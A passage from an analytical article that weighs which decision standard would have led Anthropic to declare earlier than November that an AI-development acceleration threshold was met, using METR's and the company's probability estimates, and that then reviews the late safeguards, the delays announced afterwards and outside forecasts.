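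| Cut-off of 0.25 | Met | Not met |
| Crossing must be ruled out with 95 percent confidence | Treated as met | Treated as met |
| Presumption at a measured pace of 1.5, rebuttable with 75 percent confidence | Met | Rebutted |

Preponderance is the only standard under which both figures support Anthropic's August finding. It might not have produced a declaration in November either, because the benchmark data still gave a probability of about 0.4 and METR's overall judgment was close to a tie. Anthropic had to count its expectations to declare the threshold met under this standard.

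A cut-off of 0.25 corresponds to treating a missed crossing as three times as bad as a false alarm. Under that cut-off, Anthropic would have declared the threshold met in August unless it saw less than about a 28 percent chance that its estimate was too low. The company said only that the estimate was "more likely" too high, which is consistent with any chance from almost zero to 49 percent. Outsiders can't tell whether the chance Anthropic saw was above or below 28 percent, which is a good example of why a certifier should publish a number.

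The presumption gives the same answers as the cut-off, because a developer that must be 75 percent sure it has not crossed the threshold cannot meet that standard when the probability of a crossing is above 0.25. But the presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer. An outsider who wanted a declaration in August would have needed the private report under the cut-off, whereas the presumption would have required Anthropic to explain why a figure of 1.97 didn't mean what it appeared to mean. If only published figures count, the burden would have shifted with the Opus 5.5 system card in late September instead of in August.

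The rule-out requirement produces the earliest declaration, whichever probability is right. With METR's level of noise, a central estimate has to be below about 1.54 to leave less than a 5 percent chance of a doubling, and Anthropic's was far above that. The rule might have required a declaration months earlier, because METR's review of the February report found that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, so the company had hardly begun to rule it out. But a rule this strict would also have required a declaration from a developer with a central estimate of 1.6, and nobody could have learned much from that.

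How "expect" is read matters as much as which of these rules is used. If the factor was growing by 10 percent a quarter, as in the forecast above, the 0.36 probability in August becomes 0.59 three months ahead. A company that used an ordinary preponderance standard and counted one quarter of expected growth would have declared in August too. Anthropic used the expectation part of its threshold in November, and the main puzzle in the sequence is why that part didn't lead it to declare in the summer.

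An August declaration would have come about three months sooner.

### After November 10

Anthropic made its declaration in one paragraph of a long financial document. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The company told investors it was still assessing the underlying data and "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, and that further reports would follow. It had promised in the Mythos 5.2 system card to publish more soon about overall trends in acceleration.

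Anthropic declared the threshold met before it was due to finish its preparations. In August, it planned that by the time its models reached the threshold, it would have completed its security research, monitoring and alignment assessments, and its internal testing would find more ways around its misuse safeguards than outside bounty hunters do. Mowshowitz thought then that the company was not close to completing all of this. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic's published roadmap gives January 1, 2027 as the target for comprehensive monitoring and January 15 for a framework on the pace of AI development.

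If the models themselves had crossed the threshold by July 15, as METR thought plausible, the monitoring would be more than five months late even if Anthropic met its target. If the doubling was still to come in November, the company had given itself about seven weeks' notice. The practical advantage of declaring on a forecast is this advance notice, which a developer gets only if it makes the forecast early enough.

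Later in November, Amodei announced the six-week delay to pretraining and the trial of 14-day waits before new models help with capabilities research. Neither measure was among the safeguards Anthropic had tied to this threshold, so the declaration did not automatically trigger them.

Outsiders still disagree about how much the declaration matters. FutureSearch estimated a 78 percent chance that, before May 21, 2027, Anthropic would either formally state that a model had crossed one of its next thresholds, including those for biological and cyber risks, or activate equivalent safeguards. It did not count the November declaration, because that declaration named no model. It also warned that a newly public company might worry about liability and describe new safeguards as ordinary policy updates, which would make it hard to tell whether the declaration had changed anything.

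Anthropic's next risk report, due around February 2027, will cover the first months after the declaration. It would be a sensible place for Anthropic to say by what date it expected its pace to double, and how sure it was. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an external review of these reports but did not do so in August.
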